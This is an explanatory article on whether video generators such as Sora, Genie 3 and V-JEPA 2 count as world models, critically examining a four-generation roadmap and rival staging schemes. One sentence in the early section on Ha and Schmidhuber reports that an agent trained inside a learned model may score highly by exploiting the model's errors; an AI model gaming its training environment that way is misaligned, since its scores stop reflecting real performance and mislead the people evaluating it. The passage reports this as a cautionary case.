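# Generations of video generation models and the move toward world models

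## What is a world model, and how could a video generator be one?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how the state of an environment changes, usually in response to an action. Engineers build world models so that a robot, a car or a game-playing program can predict the result of an action before taking it. A video generator produces video from text, images or earlier frames, usually for people to watch. Since 2024, researchers and companies have argued that the two are converging, because a network would have to learn how the world works to predict video well. Several surveys now rank video systems by how close they are to being world models. The best known, *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025), sorts them into four Generations.

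### The transition rule

The definition in *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) fits on one line:

$$s' \sim p(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is an action and $s'$ is the next state. The state is all the facts about a scene that determine what can happen next, whether or not a camera could see them. The sign $\sim$ means "is a sample from". The rule returns a probability distribution because the same action can have different outcomes, as when a cup knocked off a table may break or bounce. Feeding each predicted state back in as the new $s$ gives a sequence of predictions called a rollout.

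An agent rarely sees the state itself and has to work it out from observations such as camera frames. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), therefore adds a step in which the model infers the state from the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far, written $s_t \sim q(s_t \mid h_t)$. The survey's transition rule also predicts the next observation and the reward, a score for how well a learning agent is doing.

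The definition does not include choosing actions, which is the planner's job. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls world models descriptive and planners normative. Separating the two makes it possible to tell whether an agent failed because it predicted badly or because it pursued the wrong goal, and it lets one world model serve many planners. A world model can also exist without a planner, and *Agentic World Modeling* places video models in this category.

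The idea is older than deep learning, but Ha and Schmidhuber popularized the term in *World Models* (2018). They split a game-playing agent into a large model of the game and a small controller. A vision network, V, compressed each frame of the game into a short code. A memory network, M, took the codes and actions so far and predicted a distribution over the next code. The controller, C, picked actions using information from V and M. V processed each frame in isolation, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) classes as memoryless, so only M could retain information about the past. In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber justified M by arguing that a record of earlier observations improves an agent's predictions when it sees only part of its environment.

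For a task built on the shooter *Doom*, C then practised entirely inside M's predictions before playing the real game. The skills transferred, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the experiment as a cautionary case, because an agent trained inside a learned model may score highly by exploiting errors that the real game does not share.

### An external simulator or an internal representation

People use "world model" for two different things, and many of the later disputes come from sliding between them.

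"Model of the aircraft" can mean a flight simulator, which someone operates from outside, or a pilot's own sense of how the plane will respond to the controls, which nobody else can operate. AI systems differ in the same way. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned without access to the rules, and as Zidan and colleagues describe it, its model predicts only the quantities that planning requires. That model is purely internal, and a person could not watch its predictions as a game. Anyone can watch the output of a text-to-video system, but no agent inside it uses the predictions to decide anything. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had some of both, since its controller, C, planned with its predictive model, M, and the researchers could also run M as a substitute game.

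The external sense has become loose. *From Masks to Worlds* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2025) notes that "world simulator" now covers generators of explicit 3D scenes, passive video generators, and interactive games and environments.

Evidence that a video generator can serve as a simulator is often weak evidence that it represents the world internally, and vice versa. Footage of a street that looks right frame after frame supports the claim that the system can serve as a simulator, at least for someone who only wants to watch, but it doesn't show whether the network represents the cars as objects with positions and speeds. A network could also represent depth and motion internally and still be useless as a simulator because it gives users no way to act in the scene.

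Yue and colleagues also distinguish a "physical" world model, which captures how the environment evolves, from a "mental" one, which captures an agent's own intentions and preferences. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one above. Their roadmap concerns the physical kind, which responds to interventions without modelling whoever decides on them.

### How a video generator works

A minute of high-definition video at 24 frames a second contains about three billion pixels, far too many to process directly. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on its text-to-video system Sora, describes the usual way around this but omits the model's size and the make-up of its training data.

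A compression network first shrinks the video in both space and time into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a matching decoder turns latents back into pixels. The steps in between take place in latent space, the set of all possible latents. The system cuts the latent into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover a bit of the picture for a short time. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then processes these patches much as a language model processes word fragments, and it can use information from the other patches when it processes each one.

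The transformer learns by removing noise, a method known as diffusion. In training, a program takes a clean latent $z_0$ and mixes in random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_\tau = \alpha_\tau z_0 + \sigma_\tau \varepsilon$$

As the noise level $\tau$ rises, $\alpha_\tau$ shrinks and $\sigma_\tau$ grows, until only noise remains. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error in predicting $z_0$ from $z_\tau$ and a text caption. To make a new video, the system starts from pure noise, estimates the clean latent, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and repeats. It needs many small steps because the best single guess from pure noise is a blurry average of every video that would fit the caption, and each step rules some of those videos out.

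Detailed captions are important to the training. OpenAI trained a separate model to write them for all its training videos and used a GPT model to expand users' short prompts in the same style. The training objective rewards the network for recovering clean patches and has no term for mass, force or objects, so the network learns about physics only where that helps it recover the patches.

Sora denoises all the patches of a clip together, so the first and last frames take shape at the same time and influence each other. This helps keep the clip consistent. Unlike a transition rule, which runs forwards in time, this process has no built-in direction. OpenAI demonstrated this by extending one generated segment backwards in time, producing three clips with different beginnings and the same ending. A user also cannot intervene partway through the clip, because the last frame is finished at the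 same time as the first.

A frame-by-frame model, also called causal or autoregressive, produces each frame or short block of frames from past ones only. The denoising can work in the same way, except that the earlier frames stay fixed as input and the system adds the user's latest action: $p(v_{t+1} \mid v_{\le t}, a_t)$, where $v$ is a frame. Among the systems Bai and colleagues list, GameNGen and Oasis do this with diffusion for 3D games in real time, while Genie-1 does it for 2D worlds by filling in masked patches instead. Because every output becomes an input, a mistake in frame 50 is part of the input for frame 51, and the model cannot go back to correct it.

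### State, renderer and a ball behind a screen

The formula for a frame-by-frame model looks almost like the transition rule, except that it runs on frames where the rule runs on states. Yue and colleagues make the difference explicit by splitting an idealised video generator into two functions:

$$S_{t+1} = F(S_t, I_t), \qquad V_{t+1} = R(S_{t+1})$$

$S_t$ is the state. $I_t$ is the input, which can be a prompt, an image, a sound, a camera path or an action. $F$, together with the state it updates, is the world model. $R$ is the renderer, which turns a state into the pixels $V$.

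Suppose a ball rolls along a table and passes behind a screen one metre wide. The state is the pair $(x, v)$, where $x$ is the ball's distance in metres past the screen's near edge and $v$ is its speed. At each frame, which lasts 1/24 of a second, $F$ adds $v/24$ to $x$. If we ignore friction, $F$ changes $v$ only when the input includes a push. $R$ always draws the table and the screen, but it draws the ball only when $x$ is below zero or above one.

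In one video, the ball moves at half a metre a second and stays hidden behind the screen for 48 frames. In another, it moves at half that speed and stays hidden for 96. Thirty frames after the ball disappears, both videos show exactly the same picture of a table and a screen, as does a third video that never had a ball. A rule that predicts the next picture from the current one alone has to treat the first two cases alike throughout, so it must get at least one of them wrong. The rendered picture omits what the world model needs: that there is a ball, where it is, how fast it is going, and what colour it should be when it comes out. Even before the ball reaches the screen, a single frame shows its position but not its speed.

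Access to earlier frames helps a frame-by-frame model only for a limited time. Suppose the model can look back over 60 frames. It can estimate the ball's speed from the last frames before the ball vanished, and for the fast ball, those frames are still in its window when the ball is due to reappear. The slow ball stays hidden for longer, so by the sixtieth hidden frame the window contains only the table and screen, and after that the model can only guess when the ball will return. A model that kept $(x, v)$ would not have this limit.

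A whole-clip generator avoids the problem in a different way. The ball's entry and exit lie in the same grid of patches, so the network can make them agree directly, and the colour will match even if nothing tracks the ball in between. Getting the exit time right does require something equivalent to the ball's speed. One good clip could therefore come from a network that keeps track of the ball's state or from one that skilfully matches the entry and exit.

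In real systems, nobody can look up $S_t$. Yue and colleagues say that the state is implicit and that generation remains a single mapping from inputs to video, $V_{1:T} = \mathcal{G}(I)$. Such a network has no separate $F$ to test or replace, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber's system had M. Splitting the network into a world model and a renderer is a way of thinking about it, and whether anything inside it does the job of $S$ is an empirical question.

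A latent is a compressed version of one or a few frames, made so that the decoder can rebuild them. If the ball is out of sight throughout those frames, the compression network has no ball to encode, so the latent does not represent it, even though "latent" means "hidden". Any trace of the ball that survives must be in the transformer's intermediate computations.

Yue and colleagues are more optimistic about what training provides. They argue that footage from many viewpoints and moments lets a model approximate an environment whose state is effectively known, and that the model has to work from partial information only when it is used. The ball example suggests this is too optimistic, because a training clip shows the ball going behind the screen and coming out, but never shows it while it is hidden.

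### OpenAI's claim for Sora

The present debate largely starts with OpenAI's Sora report, published on 15 February 2024. OpenAI wrote that scaling up video models was "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". It based this claim on abilities that, by its account, had appeared from scale alone, without any built-in notion of 3D space or objects. As the camera moved, people and scenery moved consistently through three-dimensional space. Sora could often, though not always, keep track of people and objects that went behind something or left the frame. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger left bite marks. When a prompt mentioned *Minecraft*, Sora produced footage of the game with a player moving around.

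OpenAI also admitted failures. Sora did not model glass shattering correctly, and eating did not always change the food. Long clips grew incoherent, and objects appeared from nowhere. A newsletter article on the launch, *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, describes another error in a clip of two pirate ships fighting in a cup. The camera moves until the rim of the cup is out of frame, and then the rim rises out of the waves.

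The evidence was a set of sample videos, with no measurement of how often Sora got these things right. The videos bear mostly on the external sense of "world model", and only on part of it. The *Minecraft* example shows this limit most clearly. Sora controlled the player as well as drawing the world, so the clip cannot show how the simulated world would respond to an outside action. OpenAI's claim was about where video models were heading, so the failures it listed, such as getting glass wrong, do not contradict it.

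### What has become of Sora

OpenAI repeated the claim with more confidence in *Sora 2 is here* (September 2025). It likened the 2024 model to GPT-1, its first and now primitive language model, and suggested that the new one might be video's equivalent of GPT-3.5. In its main example, a basketball player misses a shot. OpenAI wrote that earlier video models distorted reality to satisfy the prompt, so the ball might teleport into the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 it would bounce off the backboard. In terms of the ball and the screen, the caption overrode $F$ in the older models.

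Six months later OpenAI discontinued Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power and that its research team would continue "world simulation research" for robotics. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the date developers would lose access. Competitors had overtaken Sora by then. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's text-to-video leaderboard.

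The research line lasted a little longer. On 31 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a robotics team and said it had grown out of the world-simulation work led by Aditya Ramesh, a co-author of the 2024 report (宋, 2026, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*). In November Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its researchers into the main research group. A spokesperson told Shao that OpenAI's researchers had expected at the start of the year to build robotics on models like Sora, but that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could now control robots directly. 宋 cites an Nvidia test from October in which GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 51% for a specialised robot policy.

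That is a real setback for the idea that video generation is the way to build capable robots. It is much weaker evidence about whether video generators learn physics, since OpenAI was cutting costs at the time and the Nvidia test did not involve a video model. Sora may still return in a smaller role. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported a possible comeback in October. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating to pass Sora to a start-up that would turn it into a tool for film-makers. Bill Peebles, Sora's former research head, is one of the start-up's founders. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Without them, the start-up would have to train its own video model.

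## What are the four generations in the 2025 roadmap?

In their roadmap, published in November 2025 and since revised, Yue and colleagues put both Sora and Sora 2 in Generation 2. Generation 1 models make short, plausible-looking clips, and Generation 4 would be a general simulator, which nobody has built. The roadmap is a survey citing more than 370 works, so the placements rest on the authors' reading of papers and product pages, not their own tests.

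Two of the roadmap's six authors work on the Kling Team at Kuaishou, the Chinese company that makes the Kling video generators. The roadmap puts Kling 1.0 in Generation 1 and Kling 2.1 Master in Generation 2. Neither placement looks generous. Kling 1.0 is one generation below Google's video generator Veo 3, even though it makes longer clips at higher resolution. The connection matters more for the roadmap's premise that video generation offers a "direct and comprehensive pathway" to world models, because Kuaishou sells video generators and has an interest in that being true.

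### Three abilities and four levels

The roadmap ranks systems on three axes, including faithfulness and interactiveness. Faithfulness is how well the video matches the real world and the prompt, and for how long. Yue and colleagues want a "digital cousin" of reality, a model that can produce many different scenes that could have happened, so faithfulness doesn't require copying any particular place. Interactiveness is how far a user or an agent can steer events.

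Planning here means the ability "to simulate the future evolution of a given world state", which is an unusual use of the word. A model can be strong at planning in this sense without choosing any actions, but it has to simulate a long chain of events without losing track of them. For the ball behind the screen, the model would have to apply the transition function $F$ many times and still end up with a sensible state.

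Yue and colleagues treat memory as a mechanism that improves the other abilities, not as a separate axis, so a model that doesn't retain the far side of a room would score lower on faithfulness when the camera turns back.

Generation 1 stresses faithfulness. Yue and colleagues call it "accurate simulation" in some places and "superficial simulation" in others, and "superficial" fits their description better. The clips last two to five seconds and barely satisfy a human viewer. They show the main subject and general background requested in the prompt, but they often leave out particular objects or distort the motion. Planning has not emerged at this stage, and a user can request one short action, such as "jump" or "turn left", but not "clean the table" or "find the key in several drawers".

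Generation 2 emphasizes interactiveness. Its models make longer videos and follow the prompt "perfectly", though by OpenAI's own account Sora does not always do so. They represent three-dimensional space to some extent, including how distance affects apparent size. A user can direct one subject through a series of actions or move the camera around it, usually against a fairly static background. The models can plan over about ten steps, enough to generate a video of a robot arm picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere.

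Generation 3 shifts the emphasis to planning. The models generate video of any length in real time, with dozens or even hundreds of motion steps and several things interacting at once. A user can intervene at any frame without noticing a delay, for instance by changing one object's path while the rest of the scene carries on. Yue and colleagues also require "physically intrinsic faithfulness", meaning that the model has learned the laws behind falling objects, collisions and fluids rather than just imitating how they look. They illustrate where this leads with *The Mirror*, a story by the science-fiction writer Liu Cixin about a computer that can project the world's future with arbitrary precision.

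Generation 4 adds stochasticity, the modelling of chance. Physical faithfulness stays at the level Generation 3 is assumed to have reached. In the basic stage, a model reproduces the odds of everyday events such as coin flips, newborns' sex or which way cars turn at a junction. It then moves on to rare events with large consequences, such as volcanic eruptions and financial crises. The advanced stage extends the range of scales. A model might compress ten years of change into an hour or even ten minutes by picking out the important events, or show the tiny involuntary movements of an eye. Interaction also expands to several agents acting in the simulated world, one of which makes decisions using its own mental world model.

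Yue and colleagues ask Generation 4 models to produce outcomes at the right frequencies, not just to vary their output, which diffusion models already do when they start from different noise. Those frequencies are hard to check. If one left turn in a thousand at some junction ends in a collision, a model that never produces a collision would still look right in 999 clips out of a thousand. Measuring a rate that low to within about 10% would take around 100,000 clips, because only about a hundred would contain a collision and chance would shift that count by ten or so. The description of Generation 4 gives no figure for how close the frequencies must be.

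### One cup of coffee, four times

Yue and colleagues compare the four generations using one scene, a person making coffee in a kitchen. A Generation 1 model can show a few frames of pouring water, or a still view in which a cup appears, with no connection to what the person is trying to do. A Generation 2 model can follow simple commands like "grab the cup" and show someone picking up a kettle and filling a cup, but it keeps no record of the larger task. A Generation 3 model can respond in real time to a single abstract command, "make a cup of coffee", while the kitchen's layout stays consistent. A Generation 4 model would carry out the whole procedure, from heating the water and grinding the beans to serving the coffee. In repeated runs from the same starting point, the person would sometimes spill hot water on the table.

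The example does not quite match the definitions. In it, a Generation 3 model has to keep the kitchen consistent for only "several seconds", although Generation 3 is defined by video of arbitrary length and tasks with hundreds of steps. The long task comes under Generation 4, but Generation 3 should already have mastered it. On their project page, Yue and colleagues instead have the Generation 3 model heat the water, grind the beans and pour, which fits the definitions better and leaves the accidental spill as what distinguishes Generation 4.

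### Why a key press passes and a depth map fails

The jump in interactiveness depends largely on the input a model accepts. Yue and colleagues distinguish spatial conditions, such as sketches and road maps, from navigation modes, such as key presses, trajectories and short commands. They describe each prediction step as a triplet of current scene, navigation mode and prior information, so the navigation mode roughly corresponds to the action $a$ in the transition rule.

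An input must meet three criteria to count as a navigation mode. The first is temporality, which means the signal unfolds in order over time or influences the whole video. The second is content independence, which means the signal doesn't refer to specific things in the scene or their locations, so a user could apply it to a different scene. The third is spatial reasoning, which means the model has to work out how the scene changes in space to follow the signal.

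When a player holds down the "forward" key, the presses form a sequence in time, which satisfies temporality. The command means the same thing in a kitchen as in a forest, which satisfies content independence. It also satisfies spatial reasoning, because the model has to show the near edge of a table sliding out of view faster than the far wall grows.

A depth map records the distance from the camera to each point in an image. A sequence of depth maps, one per frame, meets the criteria of temporality and spatial reasoning because it changes over time and describes three-dimensional space. It doesn't meet the criterion of content independence, because a depth sequence filmed in a kitchen contains the outlines of the worktop and the table, and nobody could use it to walk through a forest.

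A depth sequence already specifies where every surface will be in every frame, so the network only has to fill in colour and texture, which is mostly the renderer's job. With a key press, the network has to compute the new layout itself, which is the job of $F$. Footage of a walk through a kitchen can look equally good with either input, but only the footage made from key presses is evidence that the model can predict what the walker will see.

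A text instruction such as "turn left" passes all three tests, but a text description such as "a sunny kitchen" does not. The roadmap is inconsistent about whether descriptions are content-independent. Its table marks them as passing that test, while its explanation of the test lists them among the inputs that fail. Descriptions are ruled out either way, because the table also marks them as failing on temporality and spatial reasoning.

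Yue and colleagues call the navigation mode a "litmus test" of a system's maturity, but a model can accept key presses and respond to them badly. Their own placements reflect this. TrailBlazer and MotionCtrl let users steer objects along trajectories, but they are in Generation 1 because their videos are short and limited in quality, and users can control few kinds of things. SketchVideo takes only sketches, a spatial condition, but its better control and motion put it in Generation 2. Video quality therefore counts for more than the type of control, at least at the boundary between these two levels.

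### Where the systems fall

The roadmap lists general-purpose models and the number of frames each can produce. The selection below also shows how long those frames would last at 24 frames a second. The roadmap does not give frame rates, and many models run at other speeds, so these lengths are only for comparison.

| System | Generation | Frames | Length at 24 frames/s | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
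| VideoCrafter2 | 1 | 16 | 0.7 s | 512 × 320 |
| LTX-Video | 1 | 121 | 5 s | 768 × 512 |
| Kling 1.0 | 1 | 300 | 12.5 s | 1920 × 1080 |
| StreamingT2V | 1 | 1,200 | 50 s | 256 × 256 |
| Mira | 1 | 2,880 | 120 s | 384 × 240 |
| Wan 2.1 | 2 | 81 | 3.4 s | 1280 × 720 |
| Veo 3 | 2 | 192 | 8 s | 1280 × 720 |
| Sora | 2 | 480 | 20 s | 1920 × 1080 |
| APT2 | 2 | 1,440 | 60 s | 1280 × 720 |
| Sora 2 | 2 | 1,800 | 75 s | 1920 × 1080 |
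| Genie 3 | 3 | over 1,440 | over 60 s | 1280 × 720 |
| MirageLSD | 3 | "infinite" | no limit | 512 × 512 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 3 | blank | blank | blank |

Length does not separate Generation 1 from Generation 2. Yue and colleagues define a "long" video as at least 120 frames, or five seconds at 24 frames a second. They describe the class that includes Mira and StreamingT2V, both in Generation 1, as making clips of two to five seconds, but Mira produces 2,880 frames and StreamingT2V 1,200. Wan 2.1 is in Generation 2, although its videos fall below the 120-frame threshold.

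According to the roadmap, once early models could match a prompt and produce plausible motion, some researchers turned to length and speed, "sometimes at the expense of faithfulness". Models that generate long but poor video therefore stay in Generation 1. The table partly supports this, since a frame from Mira has less than a twentieth of the pixels of a frame from Sora. But if faithfulness decides a model's generation, "two to five seconds" describes a typical Generation 1 model rather than a requirement.

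The other columns don't determine the placements either. EasyAnimate V5 and its update V5.1 have the same type of network, frame count (49) and resolution, yet V5 is in Generation 1 and V5.1 is in Generation 2. V5.1's quality or control may well justify the higher placement, but the criteria at this boundary, such as coherent motion and close agreement with the prompt, are matters of degree, and the roadmap includes no scores for them.

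Yue and colleagues place Sora in Generation 2, which is named for interactiveness, even though its users cannot intervene partway through a clip. They include such models because engineers can add networks that make a trained generator follow sketches or camera paths, and they judge that Generation 2 models work better with such additions than earlier models did. For a general-purpose model like Sora, interactiveness therefore largely means how easily someone could make it interactive.

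### The boundary of Generation 3

By the full definition, a Generation 3 system obeys physical laws and can run indefinitely. Yue and colleagues use a much lower threshold for the step from Generation 2. A system crosses it when it generates video in real time, at 24 frames a second or more, and responds to navigation signals. They acknowledge that a system can show "emergent potential" for Generation 3 before it has fully consistent physics or complex multi-step planning.

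Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of explorable worlds, runs at 24 frames a second in 720p. According to the roadmap, its visual memory lasts minutes, which keeps scenes consistent when objects go out of view. Users can change the weather or the layout of the world midway. These substantial abilities demonstrate speed and control, but they don't establish that the model has learned mechanics, and a memory of minutes is not arbitrary length. The roadmap acknowledges that current Generation 3 models are still limited in the range of actions they support and in how long they stay consistent.

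Yue and colleagues are stricter with video models of games than with Genie 3. They write that most game models already respond in real time, but they place GameNGen and Oasis in Generation 2. Their reasons are weak planning, weak physical consistency, and difficulty with new viewpoints and with representing what a scene contains. Shortcomings in planning and physics do not keep Genie 3 out of a higher generation. The placement of APT2 in Generation 2 is also hard to reconcile with Genie 3's. The APT2 paper's title describes a method for real-time interactive video generation, and the model's 1,440 frames at 720p nearly match Genie 3's figures.

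The most sympathetic reading is that breadth also counts. GameNGen learned to imitate one game, *Doom*, whereas Genie 3 can create many kinds of world. Breadth would be a sensible criterion, since a simulator of one game captures little of the world outside it. But the working boundary includes only speed and control, and breadth would not explain the case of APT2.

The roadmap keeps LTX-Video in Generation 1 because the video quality is too low, even though it produces video faster than a viewer can watch it. Speed therefore counts only once a system meets a standard of visual quality, which the roadmap does not state.

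V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, poses a different problem because it renders no video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model to fill in hidden parts of a video in a learned representation space, where lists of numbers describe the content of the footage. The paper contrasts this with video generation, which has to predict details such as the exact position of every blade of grass. V-JEPA 2 can ignore such details and concentrate on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. In the roadmap's terms, it has a transition function $F$ but no renderer $R$.

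This is why the table has blank cells and why the test of 24 frames a second doesn't apply. The control requirement also fits awkwardly, because the main model learned from video without any actions. Assran and colleagues trained a second, action-conditioned model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on top of it, using less than 62 hours of robot video.

Yue and colleagues include V-JEPA 2 because it predicts how physical scenes evolve and because robots can use it to plan in places it has not seen. Those abilities are a good reason to call it a world model, but not to place it at the top of a sequence of video generators. The roadmap also describes a separate line of research, which it calls complementary to video generation, in which agents such as the Dreamer series plan with compact internal predictions instead of realistic pixels. V-JEPA 2 closely matches that description. Its success would suggest that a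 system can reach Generation 3 without generating video, which would weaken the premise that video generation is the direct way there.

*Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), another of the roadmap's Generation 3 examples, is closer to the roadmap's subject and shows how planning works in practice. It describes a model called NWM, trained to predict what a moving robot will see after a given movement. To find a way to a place shown in a photograph, a search program proposes sequences of movements, and NWM generates the view that each would lead to. The program then compares the final views with the photograph, adds a penalty for forbidden moves, and keeps the best sequence.

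The search program makes the choice, so Yue and colleagues credit the model with too much when they describe NWM as "self-navigated". Bar and colleagues are also more careful about where this works. They report planning in environments familiar from training. In unfamiliar ones, NWM can generate an imagined route from a single picture, which is a weaker ability because the route may not match the real place.

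The paper's tables list no Generation 4 systems, and the authors write that modelling at very small and very large scales remains largely unexplored. Their project page does list two, NWM and AETHER, a model that predicts video and plans from an agent's own viewpoint. But the page also lists NWM under Generation 3, and the paper puts AETHER in Generation 2. The paper's classification is safer to follow. NWM samples its predictions at random, as diffusion models do, but Bar and colleagues built it to find routes, which has little to do with eruptions or decade-long forecasts.

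### Parallel abilities, numbered levels

Yue and colleagues describe the Generations as an "evolutionary ladder" in which each level extends the one below it. They also write that faithfulness, interactiveness and planning develop "in parallel rather than appearing sequentially". They reconcile the two statements by explaining that each Generation is named for the main focus of research at that stage, while all three abilities keep improving.

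This mostly works as an account of the field's history. Control improved as videos became longer and more faithful, and researchers worked on interaction before faithfulness was finished, although the generations' names could suggest otherwise. The account works less well for planning, which, according to the roadmap, is absent from Generation 1 and first appears in Generation 2.

It is harder to assign a generation to a system whose abilities are uneven. The roadmap puts game models in Generation 2 and Genie 3 in Generation 3, but ranking systems by either their weakest or their strongest ability would not reproduce those placements. Using the weakest ability would move Genie 3 down to Generation 2, because its physics falls short of the Generation 3 standard, while using the strongest would move the fast, controllable game models up to Generation 3. Neither rule works for V-JEPA 2, which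 has no visual quality to rate.

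## Do other ways of staging the field agree?

Other surveys of the field agree with Yue and colleagues that no existing system has reached the final stage. Most also treat the ability to intervene partway through a video as a major step. They disagree about what the final stage would look like, and some don't use stages at all. V-JEPA 2, which fits awkwardly in Generation 3, would be in the first stage of one of the other schemes.

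### Two more ladders

Bai and colleagues published their ladder in October 2025, a month before the roadmap. They argue for a single route to what they call a true world model, which needs three parts. A generative part predicts the next state and what it would look like. An interactive loop works out the state from observations and chooses actions, so the planner belongs to the model here, although most definitions keep it separate. A memory carries the past forward:

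$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_t, a_{t-1})$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory at time $t$, $z_t$ is the model's current estimate of the state, and $a_{t-1}$ is the last action. While the ball from the earlier example is behind the screen, $h_t$ would have to retain its position and speed.

Stage I consists of masked models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of text, images or sound. Stage II models use a single network and one method to handle several of these media. Stage III systems respond to a stream of user actions, Stage IV adds lasting memory, and Stage V combines all of this into a true world model.

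A Stage V world would have persistence, agency and emergence. It would continue to exist and accumulate consequences between a user's visits. Several agents, human or artificial, would pursue their own goals in it, and their actions would produce large-scale patterns, such as social structures, that nobody scripted.

Physical accuracy is not on that list. Bai and colleagues point out that a world with its own history has no outside record to check it against, and they leave open how to measure its coherence. A fantasy kingdom full of magic could therefore reach Stage V if it stayed consistent, but it would fail Generation 3, which requires real mechanics. Conversely, a simulator that gave the right odds of a crash at a road junction would meet Generation 4's requirement about chance events even if the junction didn't exist between sessions.

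Bai and colleagues present the stages as the field's historical evolution, but some of their examples are out of chronological order. Stage III includes TextWorld, a 2018 platform for text-based games, and Stage IV includes Transformer-XL, a 2019 language network, while all the Stage II examples date from 2023 or later. The stages aren't a technical lineage either. GameNGen and Oasis, both in Stage III, generate frames by diffusion rather than by filling in masks, and Bai and colleagues drop the focus on masking from that stage onwards because few researchers have built interactive masked models. Bai was also the lead author of Meissonic, a masked image generator listed under Stage I, which may help explain why the stages start with masked models.

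In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead ask what it means for an image or video generator to get better. They model their five levels on OpenAI's staged roadmap for general AI, whose first three stages are chatbots, reasoners and agents. A Level 1 system makes a picture from a prompt. A Level 2 system also obeys one explicit condition, such as a depth map or a reference photograph. A Level 3 system can take in many conditions, or a whole history of edits, in a single pass. A Level 4 system calls the generator repeatedly, checks the results, and decides what to do next and when to stop. At Level 5, the output follows physical and causal rules, so changing the action changes the outcome correctly.

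Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the user or the system decides what to do next. A system that makes ten successive edits to a portrait is still at Level 3 if the user chooses each one. If the system detects on its own that the face has changed by the sixth edit and goes back to fix it, it is showing a Level 4 ability.

Level 5 concerns world models, and Wu, Yang and colleagues make causal faithfulness its central test. They argue that a realistic driving video that does not follow the steering command is worse than useless for training a driving program, because the program would learn the wrong consequences of steering. They label the level "future" but list GameNGen, Oasis and Genie 2 as its representative methods and call such systems the most fully realised demonstrations so far.

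That list conflicts with the claim that each level includes all the abilities below it. GameNGen turns key presses into frames of *Doom*. It doesn't make pictures from arbitrary prompts, as a Level 1 system does, or plan, check its work and decide when to stop, as a Level 4 system does. If it demonstrates a Level 5 ability, a system can have that ability without having all the lower-level ones.

### Version numbers as generations

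Companies also describe their products in generations. OpenAI made the most ambitious of these claims when it compared the step from Sora to Sora 2 with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-3.5. Taken literally, the comparison means that video generation advanced as far in 19 months as language models did over three releases.

OpenAI's comparison is about how much the clips improved. Yue and colleagues put both versions of Sora in Generation 2, and the other schemes would also keep them together, since both turn a prompt into a finished clip with no way for a user to intervene partway through. OpenAI gave no threshold separating a GPT-2 of video from a GPT-3 of video, so nobody can check the placement. GPT-3.5 was also the model behind the first ChatGPT. If OpenAI meant that video was about to become a mass product as ChatGPT did, the prediction did not hold for Sora, which closed seven months later.

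Google DeepMind's numbering of its Genie models follows how long each model stays coherent, which is easier to measure. According to Bai and colleagues, Genie 1 had a memory of 16 frames, Genie 2 stayed coherent for about a minute, and Genie 3 stays coherent for several minutes. They still put all three in Stage III, because a few minutes is far from a world that persists.

Other companies use the language of generations to mark a new feature. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes PixVerse's R1 as the company's next-generation world model and highlights that users can change the scene by speaking to it. Version numbers like these order one company's releases, but they can't show whether Genie 3 is ahead of Sora 2, because each company counts from its own starting point.

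### Sorting systems without rungs

Liu, Ni and colleagues describe trends rather than stages in interactive video models. Systems are moving from single uses, such as one kind of game, towards general use. Generated worlds are moving from frozen scenes seen by one user towards worlds that change by themselves and hold several agents. Interaction is starting to include sound and touch as well as vision. A system can be far along one trend and have hardly started on another. In WonderWorld, for example, a user can walk through a 3D scene built from one photograph, but nothing in the scene moves.

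Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, go further and sort video world models on two independent axes. The first is what the model predicts. Some models predict frames, or compressed frames that a decoder will turn into video, and others predict abstract features that nobody needs to see. The second axis is how actions reach the model. It may receive none, it may get a complete list before the rollout starts, or it may accept new ones as the rollout proceeds. Crossing the two axes gives six cells:

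| | No actions | Actions fixed in advance | New actions during the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicts frames** | Sora | GAIA-1, Vista (driving) | GameNGen, Genie 3 |
| **Predicts features** | V-JEPA 2, main training | V-JEPA 2-AC, scoring fixed candidate actions | V-JEPA 2-AC, controlling a robot |

V-JEPA 2 fits this scheme because a cell describes one way of training or using a model, and the same network can occupy several cells. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version trained on robot data, can compare a few candidate sequences of movements and pick the best. It can also do this in a closed loop, where the robot carries out the first part of the plan, looks again and replans. When the main V-JEPA 2 model fills in a hidden stretch of video, it often has frames from before and after the gap. Wu, Luo and colleagues point out that this is not forecasting, and they regard such a model as preparation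 for a world model rather than a complete one.

The grid does not rank systems by quality. GameNGen and Genie 3 share a cell although they differ in breadth. A model that accepted key presses but responded wrongly to all of them would also belong in that cell.

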